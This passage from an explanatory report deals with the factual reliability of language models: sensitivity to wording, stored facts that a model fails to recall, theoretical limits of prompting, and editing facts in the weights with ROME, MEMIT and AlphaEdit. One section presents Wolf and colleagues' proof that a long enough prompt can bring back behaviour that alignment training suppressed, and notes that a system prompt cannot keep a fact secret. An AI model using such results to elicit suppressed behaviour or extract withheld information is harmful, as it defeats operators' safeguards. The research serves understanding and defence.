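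The table shows some of their results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The majority grade is the most common grade across all wordings of a question, including the original.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority grade | Original and majority grades differ | Two or more different grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
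| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 62.4% | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 56.3% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 28.8% | 17.2% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy did not change, although the original grade differed from the majority grade on 23.1% of the questions, close to the highest rate on any of the four sets. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent, and so were Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning.

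These grades were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so some of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short and difficult factual questions, the two grades for Qwen3 1.7B differed in 21.8% of cases. The model was right only about 1% of the time by either measure, so nearly all of those changes must have been between guessing wrongly and declining, which is still a nuisance for users.

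Rewording a multiple-choice question can also change a model's answer. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had 34 models answer questions from six tests in the original wording and five rewordings, always with the options in the same order. On average, a model gave two or more different answers to 15% to 30% of the questions. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but most of them scored lower on the rewordings. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the older tests during training and remembered the original wording.

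Tests that use ordinary rewordings may also miss the ones that cause the most errors. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword questions so that they keep their meaning but lead other models to answer wrongly. They tested each model only on questions it had first answered correctly. GPT-5 then answered a single rewording wrongly in 4.5% to 10% of cases, and at least one of five rewordings wrongly in 12% to 26%, depending on the question set and the size of the rewording model. Qwen2.5 3B got at least one of five wrong in 71% to 87% of cases. Users don't choose their words to make a chatbot fail, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to everyday use.

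### Facts that some questions do not reach

Faghih and colleagues found that when a model answered a question incorrectly, it often answered at least one rewording correctly. In some cases, counting these successes would have raised a model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points. The leading explanation is that the model's weights contain the fact, but only some wordings lead the model to produce it.

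A correct answer to one of several wordings is weak evidence by itself that the model has stored the fact, because each rewording is another chance to guess. If a model guesses correctly 10% of the time and its guesses are independent, it will get at least one of six wordings right 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). Studies that test for the stored fact in some other way provide better evidence.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and added the right answer if it had not come up. They trained a simple classifier on other questions to judge from a model's internal vectors whether an answer was correct. For each question, they measured how often a method ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The classifier outperformed every method based on the model's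 output probabilities, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3.

Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Gemma never produced the full name, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier ranked it first. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, so these cases don't show that a better-worded question would have elicited the right answer. The researchers used only one wording for each question.

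In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) varied the questions and used larger models. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it a Wikipedia article up to the point where the fact appears, and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about it. They then asked four questions without the article. Two followed the article's direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either task with the article, and as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. Each model answered every question eight times, and more than half of the gradable answers had to be right.

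| Model | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |

Part of the gap between the first two columns comes from the stricter test for recall, which requires success on four questions instead of one task. But a gap remains under an easier rule. GPT-5 answered both same-direction questions for only 83% of the facts it had stored, and both reverse questions for 74%. Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but it directly recalled 85% of the stored facts in the first group and 63% in the second.

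Reasoning probably helps because the model writes down related facts first, and these serve as context much as the Wikipedia article did. In models trained specifically to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Simply prompting the Gemma models to think step by step made them more likely to give the right answer once, but less likely to give it reliably.

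Rewording questions can change individual answers without changing the overall success rate. In the ten-question example above, the original and the first rewording both score 60%, although four answers change. This could explain why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing, a result that seems to contradict the idea that wording determines access. Their 104 statistical tests compared overall success rates on formal and conversational versions of the same questions. The findings are consistent if rarity and reversed questions make recall harder in general, while a change of wording helps with some facts and hurts with others. In that case, an operator can roughly predict which kinds of fact will cause trouble, but has to test different wordings to find out which ones cause errors.

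### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the tests themselves. Many multiple-choice tests count the most probable option as the model's answer, but the model might write something different. Strict rules for extracting answers from a reply can also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

To measure the effect, Hua and colleagues tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply meant the same as the right answer. On the science test ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points with the probability method and 0.5 points with the judge. Using the judge also made the rankings of four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.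 The scoring method may therefore explain much of some older findings, perhaps including the 76-point swing. It could also explain part of the 15% to 30% that Lunardi and colleagues found, since they too took the most probable token as the answer.

The paper's evidence supports a narrower claim than its conclusion suggests. The templates changed the instructions and the answer format around each question, but not the question itself. A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers, and the paper's own data contain many. Human annotators marked the replies to 50 questions from each of six tests, and only 73% of these questions got the same mark, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. The share was 52% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and 88% on SimpleQA. The replies came from GPT-4.1 mini, which answered only about 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the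 tests by Faghih and colleagues, so most of the stable marks on that test were probably for answers that were always wrong.

### Voting and consistency training

Asking several times and taking the most common answer is an obvious remedy, but it strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often, right or wrong. With two possible answers and five independent attempts, if a model is right 70% of the time on a question, the majority answer would be right 84% of the time, but if the model is right 30% of the time, the majority answer would be right only 16% of the time.

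The measured accuracy gains from voting are small. Gekhman and colleagues found that a vote among 1,000 answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 22.0%. Lunardi and colleagues had models reason through each question five times and took a vote among the answers, which typically added less than 3% to accuracy and made the answers about 7% less consistent across wordings. Faghih and colleagues found that using the majority grade across wordings changed accuracy by between −4.7 and +3.8 percentage points.

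Faghih and colleagues also had models write their own rewordings of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but those six also gave more wrong ones, because most of them declined less often. This makes the method a poor choice for an operator who wants the model to admit ignorance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, went from 9% to 12% correct and from 40% to 68% wrong.

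Consistency training changes the model's weights instead of the prompt. Hejabi and colleagues put each question to a model in 4 to 15 prompt formats. If more than half of the formats lead to the same answer, they train the model to give that answer in all of them, and they move its less confident predictions closer to its more confident ones. Otherwise, they skip the question. The method uses no answer key. On 11 sets of language tasks, it raised the agreement of Qwen2.5 3B by 11.6 percentage points and its average F1, a measure of correct classification, by 8.9. The tasks required choosing among fixed labels or options, so the gains may not carry over to open factual questions.

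Yu, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on difficult rewordings of factual questions, then tested it on new rewordings. The share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. Training evidently made the model more reliable at giving answers it could already produce, though it lost some that it had produced only occasionally. On PopQA, a question set not used in the training, the share correct in every wording rose from 3.8% to 8.1%.

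Neither accuracy nor consistency can substitute for the other. On two of the tasks Hejabi and colleagues used, agreement rose slightly while F1 fell, because the majority answer was often wrong and the training reinforced it. In the tests by Lunardi and colleagues, Falcon 7B and two BLOOM models had identical scores on all six tests, between 22% and 27%, which is what a model would get by always choosing the same option number. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent. A chatbot that recommends the closed eating disorder helpline however people ask is perfectly consistent too. An operator who trains for consistency without checking the majority answer could make that mistake harder to notice.

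## Formal limits on what a prompt can do

An operator whose chatbot keeps recommending an eating disorder helpline that has closed can always try another wording. An experiment can show that a hundred wordings fail, but not that the next one will. To prove that no prompt can produce a given result, researchers need a mathematical model of prompting. Each model makes simplifying assumptions, and its results apply to a commercial chatbot only to the extent that those assumptions hold for it.

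### A prompt as evidence

A common approach treats a language model as a weighted mixture of sources. A source is anything that produces text in a consistent way, such as encyclopedias, travel blogs or novels set in an alternative Europe. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the probability of a text as

p(text) = w₁P₁(text) + w₂P₂(text) + …

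Here Pᵢ(text) is the probability that source i would produce the text, and the weights w add up to 1. A prompt multiplies each source's weight by how well that source predicts the prompt. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1 again:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × Pᵢ(prompt) / p(prompt)

The answer then comes from the reweighted mixture:

p(answer | prompt) = new w₁ × P₁(answer | prompt) + new w₂ × P₂(answer | prompt) + …

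To compare two sources, divide one new weight by the other. The term p(prompt) cancels, which leaves

new w₁ / new w₂ = (w₁ / w₂) × (P₁(prompt) / P₂(prompt))

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form: the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* why training should lead a language model to approximate this calculation without anyone programming it to. During training, the model predicts text from many sources without being told which one it is reading. The best possible predictor under these conditions tracks how probable each source is, and training to reduce prediction errors pushes the model towards doing the same. Small networks trained on simple data come very close to this ideal. For large commercial models, the mixture is an idealisation, because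 limited data, imperfect training and unusual prompts can make a model depart from it.

### How many sentences it takes to move the Eiffel Tower

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting odds are 1 to 1,000,000 that a prompt comes from a source placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome rather than Paris. The prompt contains sentences such as "After climbing the Eiffel Tower, we walked to the Colosseum", each 20 times as probable in a Rome source as in a Paris source. If the sentences are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so after n sentences the odds of Rome are 20ⁿ to 1,000,000. The table also shows a less famous building, which starts at odds of 1 to 1,000.

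| Independent sentences | Probability of Rome, Eiffel Tower | Probability of Rome, less famous building |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.002% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 89% |
| 4 | 14% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 76% | 99.97% |
| 6 | 98% | over 99.99% |

Rome overtakes Paris when n, the number of sentences, exceeds log(1,000,000) / log(20) ≈ 4.6, so the operator needs five sentences. Because the required number grows logarithmically, a fact learned a thousand times more firmly takes only about 2.3 more sentences.

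Repeating one sentence is much less effective. The probability of two sentences is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. A Paris source that has once put the tower in Rome, perhaps as a joke, is quite likely to do it again, so the repetition is only weak evidence of a Rome source. If each repetition is only 1.5 times as probable in a Rome source, the operator needs 28 sentences instead of five. This is consistent with the experiments in which further repetitions of a false capital added little, while a connected passage with new details worked better than a single sentence.

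The mixture may also explain why a single false sentence often overrides even famous facts, although this finding seems to fit it less well. The training data contain sources such as reading exercises, where the right answer is whatever the passage states, and a short statement followed by a question looks like one of these. If the prompt says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model can answer "Rome" without giving any weight to texts in which the tower really stands there, and it may still name a Paris airport as the nearest one.

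### When a prompt is enough

In the mixture, the probability of an answer is a weighted average of the probabilities that the sources assign to it given the prompt, so it cannot exceed the highest of these. A prompt also cannot raise a source's weight from zero, because it only multiplies that weight by a likelihood.

Genewein and colleagues use this to derive conditions under which prompting can work. A good enough prompt exists if the operator wants the behaviour of a single source that had some weight after training. The prompt may have to be long, but it can be ordinary text. Prompting can fail if the target is a mixture of several sources or requires behaviour substantially different from anything in the training mixture. In those cases the operator may have to change the model's weights.

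One study tested the limits of prompting with coin flips, for which the best possible predictions can be calculated exactly. The researchers trained small networks on sequences from coins with every possible bias, then tried to adapt them to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. None of the 64 possible six-flip prompts gave optimal predictions, but a "soft prompt" of the same length did. A soft prompt is made of vectors that a program adjusts freely, so they need not correspond to any word or, in this case, coin flip.

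The harder target was a coin drawn at random from two, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. After a prompt of ten heads and ten tails, the network predicts as if the coin were roughly fair, and one more head raises its prediction of heads only from 50% to 52%. For the two-coin target, the right prediction after that head is 68%, because the 80% coin is now more likely. Adding more flips only brings the network's predictions closer to those for a coin with a single known bias. No prompt that Genewein and colleagues tried, including soft prompts of 25 vectors, produced the best possible predictions, but retraining all the weights did.

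An operator who wants to replace a fact usually wants one definite version of the world, which is the favourable case. The condition about new behaviour is harder to apply, because nobody can list the sources in a commercial model's mixture. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) adds that the best text prompts depend heavily on the training data, so an operator who does not know the data can find them only by trial and error.

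The limit also weakens as the mixture grows. Genewein and colleagues consider an ideal predictor whose mixture includes every source that a computer program could simulate. A prompt can bring this predictor arbitrarily close to any computable target, but the prompt may need to be extremely long. Whether short prompts would be enough is an open problem.

### Why suppressed answers can come back

In the example above, the operator's six sentences raise the probability of Rome to 98%. If a user then adds one independent sentence that is 20 times as probable in a Paris source, the probability of Rome falls to 76%, and a second such sentence lowers it to 14%. Two sentences are enough to outweigh the operator's six because the model's stored knowledge already favours Paris.

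Wolf and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for unwanted behaviour. They split the mixture into a part that shows the behaviour, with weight α, and a part that does not. If α is above zero, some prompt can bring the behaviour back, and the number of sentences it needs is at most

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

β measures how much each sentence helps to tell the two parts apart, and ε is how closely the model must match the unwanted part. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only log(1,000)/β sentences. An operator's instruction at the start of the context makes the required text longer, roughly in proportion to the instruction's own length, but does not rule it out. This is another reason not to rely on a system prompt to keep a fact secret.

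The proof assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, and that the unwanted part produces bad output after every prompt. Nobody can extract such a part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 13B as a stand-in. The original chat model's behaviour worsened at about the rate the theory predicted. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the version before alignment training. They conjecture that this training may make a behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

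These results apply to a model on its own. A company can also limit the length of messages or use separate software to block certain replies, and the theorem does not cover such blocking. It does cover software that generates n replies and shows the best one, which adds only log(n)/β to the required prompt length.

### What a prompt can change inside the model

The mixture describes what a model computes but not how. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) looks instead at the attention layers, where text from the prompt affects the rest of the context. It studies prefix-tuning, which puts freely adjustable vectors in front of the input at every layer. A prefix can reproduce the effect of any text prompt, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to text prompts.

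In an attention head, each token divides its attention among the tokens it can read, and the shares add up to 1. If a prefix takes the share a, then

new attention to a content token = (1 − a) × old attention

where the content is all the text after the prefix. Suppose the last token of a question gives 60% of its attention to "Eiffel", 30% to "city" and 10% to everything else. If a prefix takes half, the shares become 30%, 15% and 5%. The ratio is still 6 : 3 : 1, whatever the prefix contains. The head's output becomes

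new output = a × (vector from the prefix) + (1 − a) × old output

The prefix can push this attention head's output in some direction, but it cannot change how the head divides its attention among the question's tokens. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that determine that division.

Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while the best prefix they found gave 0%. When they trained a model on four tasks at once, including both sorting orders, a prefix could make it perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two learned skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% accuracy on a task that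 required a new skill, counting how often each digit occurred.

For a text prompt, the restriction is exact only in the first attention layer. Later layers receive vectors that the prompt has already altered, so attention within the question can change there, though less freely than with fine-tuning. Petrov and colleagues confirmed the first-layer result in a LLaMA model but left open how much it limits large models as a whole. The restriction probably matters little for replacing a fact, since a model that can copy "Rome" from its context needs no new skill. The researchers expect prompting to fail at tasks such as translating into a language the model has never seen, even with many examples.

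### How a prompt can also be a universal approximator

A few months later, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved a seemingly opposite result in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. With a suitable prefix, a single attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any desired accuracy, and a deeper transformer can do the same for functions of whole sequences.

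The prefix works like a table in which each entry has a location and an output value. The attention head compares the input with every location and averages the output values, giving the most weight to the entries closest to the input. With enough entries, this average can approximate any continuous curve.

The two results are compatible because the table does not require the head to change how it divides attention within the content. In the single-head proof, the content is one vector, so there is nothing to divide, and the input determines only which prefix entries get attention. Petrov (2025) gives the same explanation in *Universal In-context Approximation*. However, such tables do not seem to form in practice. In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined for the earlier paper, the division of attention among the prefix vectors hardly varied with the input.

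The proof also assumes conditions that no operator works under. The researchers chose the model's weights instead of training them, and the prefix can contain any numbers, not just the vectors of real words. The prefix length that the proof guarantees is sufficient is enormous. In the smallest case it covers, where vectors have nine dimensions, halving the permitted error multiplies that length by 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits. Shorter prefixes may work, but *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that a one-layer, one-head transformer can need exponentially many soft-prompt vectors to memorise a dataset.

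Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that specially chosen weights are unnecessary, because a soft prompt can make even a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions. Since an untrained layer has learned no facts, the prompt must supply all the information about the function. To control factual outputs this way, an operator would have to put the answers to all possible questions into the prompt, which would leave little need for a language model.

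### Which answers short text prompts can reach

Operators of commercial chatbots usually write prompts in words. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked which outputs such prompts can produce. They call an output reachable from a given text if placing some prompt of at most k tokens before that text makes the output the model's top choice.

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" proves a limit for a single attention layer. If the existing text pushes the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it, and the size of the push that a prompt can overcome grows in proportion to k. The paper also reports a computer search for prompts of up to ten tokens for Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B. Starting from snippets of Wikipedia, the search found prompts that made the actual next word the model's top choice in over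 97% of cases. It succeeded with the model's own 75 most likely words in at least 85% of cases, and with tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary in 46% of cases for Falcon 7B. The true figures may be higher, since the search could have missed prompts that work.

Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens the program could make most likely, the initially unlikely ones did not generally need longer prompts than the initially likely ones. This conflicts with the Eiffel Tower calculation, where a stronger prior always requires more evidence. However, the program could use meaningless strings, and the mixture model is least reliable for text unlike anything in the training data.

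The program found a separate prompt for each snippet and controlled only one token, so these results don't show that a ten-token system prompt can make a chatbot state almost anything. A system prompt has to work for every question users ask. If it makes the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model must still say that the Louvre is in Paris. *GenCtrl* (2026) tested newer models with requests in a dialogue and found that control was far from perfect overall. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B could reliably produce an even or odd number as requested, but the success of other models depended on the starting input.

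### Prompts that are too short or too long

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the best single text prompt for a set of questions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This holds even when the set contains only one question and answer. An operator can still find a prompt that works well enough, but the result helps to explain why prompt writing relies on trial and error.

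They also show by counting that short prompts cannot produce every long answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens but 10¹⁰⁰ answers of 20 tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, each prompt leads to one answer to a given question, so ten-token prompts cannot produce most of those answers. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) make a related argument about language itself in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*. If there are more possible tasks than a prompt can distinguish, the model must confuse some of them, and neither more data nor a larger model removes the error. "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome" is a small example, because it doesn't specify how the tower got there.

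Yu, Liu and colleagues prove that a short prompt's effect on each new token shrinks as the answer gets longer. This gives some theoretical support to the worry that a system prompt loses influence over a long conversation. A very long prompt, by contrast, makes the question such a small part of the context that the model gives nearly the same answer to every question of the same length with the same last token. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for learned prefixes, which change attention more the longer they are relative to the input.

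The theorems apply to any transformer with fixed weights, including commercial models, but they do not give the length at which the problems begin. Chatbots regularly answer short questions after reading long documents, so their upper limit must be far beyond the length of an ordinary system prompt. Yu, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's, and prove that this can avoid both problems for some models and tasks. A factual answer is often one word, so the fading of short prompts should matter more for long reports and conversations.

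Their last result concerns an operator who keeps rewriting a prompt until it passes a set of test questions. The final prompt may fit those questions and fail on others. Their formula requires about 945,000 test questions, again with a vocabulary of 100,000, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the success rate on new questions is within ten percentage points of the test result, whichever 100-token prompt the operator ends up with. This is a worst-case figure. If the operator finishes the prompt first and then tests it on randomly chosen questions that played no part in writing it, a standard statistical bound gives the same guarantee with 185 questions.

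## Editing facts directly in the weights

A prompt has to override the model's stored answer every time someone asks a question. An operator with a copy of the weights can instead try to change the stored answer. The best-known methods find a layer that seems to hold the fact and calculate a small change to one of its matrices. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should do so without being told to in the prompt, and should still place the Louvre in Paris.

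### A layer as a memory

Each feed-forward layer has two weight matrices. The first turns the vector at the current token into a key, k. The second, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the layer adds back to the token's vector. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which keys stand for subjects and values for facts about them. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the tower and the value encodes attributes such as its location in Paris.

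They looked for the layers that matter with a method called causal tracing:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its internal vectors.
2. They run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one saved vector, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

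Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original value of one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

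### ROME: one fact in one layer

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from the same paper, changes W in a single middle layer. For the Eiffel Tower it works like this:

1. The software collects the key at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" after 50 short random texts and takes the average, k\*.
2. It adjusts a vector, v\*, until the model says "Rome" when v\* replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" much as they were, so that the model still treats it as a tower.
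3. It changes W so that k\* returns v\* and the existing keys K return values as close as possible to their old ones, V.

In symbols, the last step is to minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C = KKᵀ measures how strongly the existing keys point along each direction. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

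Multiplying Ŵ by some other key, k, shows what happens to other subjects:

Ŵk = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

Every subject receives a share, s, of the tower's change. The tower's own share is 1, and the Louvre's should be close to 0. ROME uses C to reduce the share for keys in directions that existing keys use heavily, but this increases the share for keys in rarely used directions. Suppose keys had only two numbers, with (1, 1) for the tower and (1, 0) for the Louvre, and C had 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because existing keys use the first direction more heavily. The Louvre's share would be (1/9) / (10/9) = 10%, compared with 50% if the formula ignored C. A subject with the key (0, 1) would receive 90% instead of 50%.

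On GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 99.9% of exact questions and 99.1% of reworded ones. The score for neighbouring facts fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. The researchers also edited GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model then credited Curie with the first vaccine, but it still gave the same field as before for another physicist, Robert Millikan.

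A ROME edit works in one direction. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a prompt about the tower's location leads to "Rome", but a question about Rome's most famous landmark uses a different key, so changing that answer requires a separate edit.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts in several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, minimises the total error on old and new facts:

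‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

K₀ and V₀ are the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ are the new ones. The solution is

Ŵ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

R is the difference between the values the matrix should return and those it returns now. C₀ has the same function as C in ROME, but includes a multiplier that sets how heavily the old facts are weighted.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one problem. ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows some error. For a single new fact with key k₁, MEMIT's formula moves the value a/(1 + a) of the way to its target, where a = k₁ᵀC₀⁻¹k₁. If a = 9, for example, the value moves 90% of the way.

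MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first works out what the vector at the end of "Eiffel Tower" should be after layer 8 for the model to say "Rome". It then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, and runs the model again. Next, it changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining difference, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest.

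After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on exact questions, 88.6% on reworded ones and 73.7% on neighbouring facts, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, making the same edits one after another, scored about 50% on all three, which is chance level because each test compares only two answers.

### AlphaEdit: leaving preserved keys alone

MEMIT trades errors on old facts against errors on new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid that trade by confining the change to directions that a set of preserved keys does not use. They construct a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0, so that for any change Δ,

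(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

Every preserved key therefore returns its old value. The software then chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

These terms fit the new facts, keep the change small and protect the facts from earlier edits, whose keys are Kₚ.

In the two-number example, suppose the Louvre and all other preserved subjects have keys along the first direction. P sets the first number of every key to zero. The Louvre's key becomes (0, 0), so the edit cannot affect it. The tower's key becomes (0, 1), which is enough for the edit to store the new value. If the tower's key had been (1, 0), AlphaEdit could not have edited it.

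Real keys seldom leave a direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues compute P from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how heavily those keys use it, is below 0.01. The guarantee is therefore only approximate, and it applies only to the sampled facts. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites work showing that the errors from this approximation build up over successive edits. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits.

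| Method | Exact question | Reworded question | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit, which protects a sample of Wikipedia facts during editing, did much better than the older methods, but its score for the facts closest to the edited ones still fell by more than 21 points.

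*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced these AlphaEdit scores to within about one point. The method also worked on Qwen2.5 3B, but on Gemma 2 2B it reached only 45% on exact questions. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because Gemma has an extra step that rescales each feed-forward layer's output, so the edit no longer adds what the formula specifies.

### Natural questions and free-form answers

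The scores so far measure which of two answers is more probable, but users read whole replies. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections. They used six editing methods to correct three models' mistakes on these questions, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The edits succeeded 96% of the time on average under the usual tests in editing research, but 39% of the time under a realistic test. Scores on CounterFact also fell, from 97% to 56%, so the new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

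To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one feature of the test at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
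| Another model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The third row is without teacher forcing, in which the test gives the model the correct answer's earlier tokens as it predicts each later one. With teacher forcing, if the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the test gives the model "Horacio" before it predicts the surname, even if the model would have begun with another name.

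The largest drop came from letting the model finish its reply. The usual test cuts the reply to the length of the right answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another reply began correctly with "April 1st" but then contradicted itself. Many edits had therefore inserted the new fact, but the edited models could not use it in a sound answer. The second row matters to operators too, because nearly every commercial chatbot has instructions before the user's question.

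The papers that introduced the older methods had already reported some of these weaknesses. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical method for large-scale use. In their study, 15 volunteers rated text from ROME-edited models as somewhat less fluent than text from models edited with a form of fine-tuning, a loss that the automatic scores had missed. According to its paper, MEMIT handles only simple facts with a subject, relation and object, and does not cover spatial reasoning. An operator therefore can't assume that moving the tower also changes the nearest airport.

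*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) improves on this for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words and can use the text on both sides of a gap. Its method fits each edit to many partly hidden versions of a sentence, including ones that hide the subject instead of the answer. Success on reversed questions rose from 22% to 63% in one model and from 20% to 84% in another, while published editors for ordinary language models gained less than three points. On QAEdit, 33% and 45% of previously wrong answers became at least partly correct in the two models, which suggests that free-form answers are still difficult.

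### Where to make the edit

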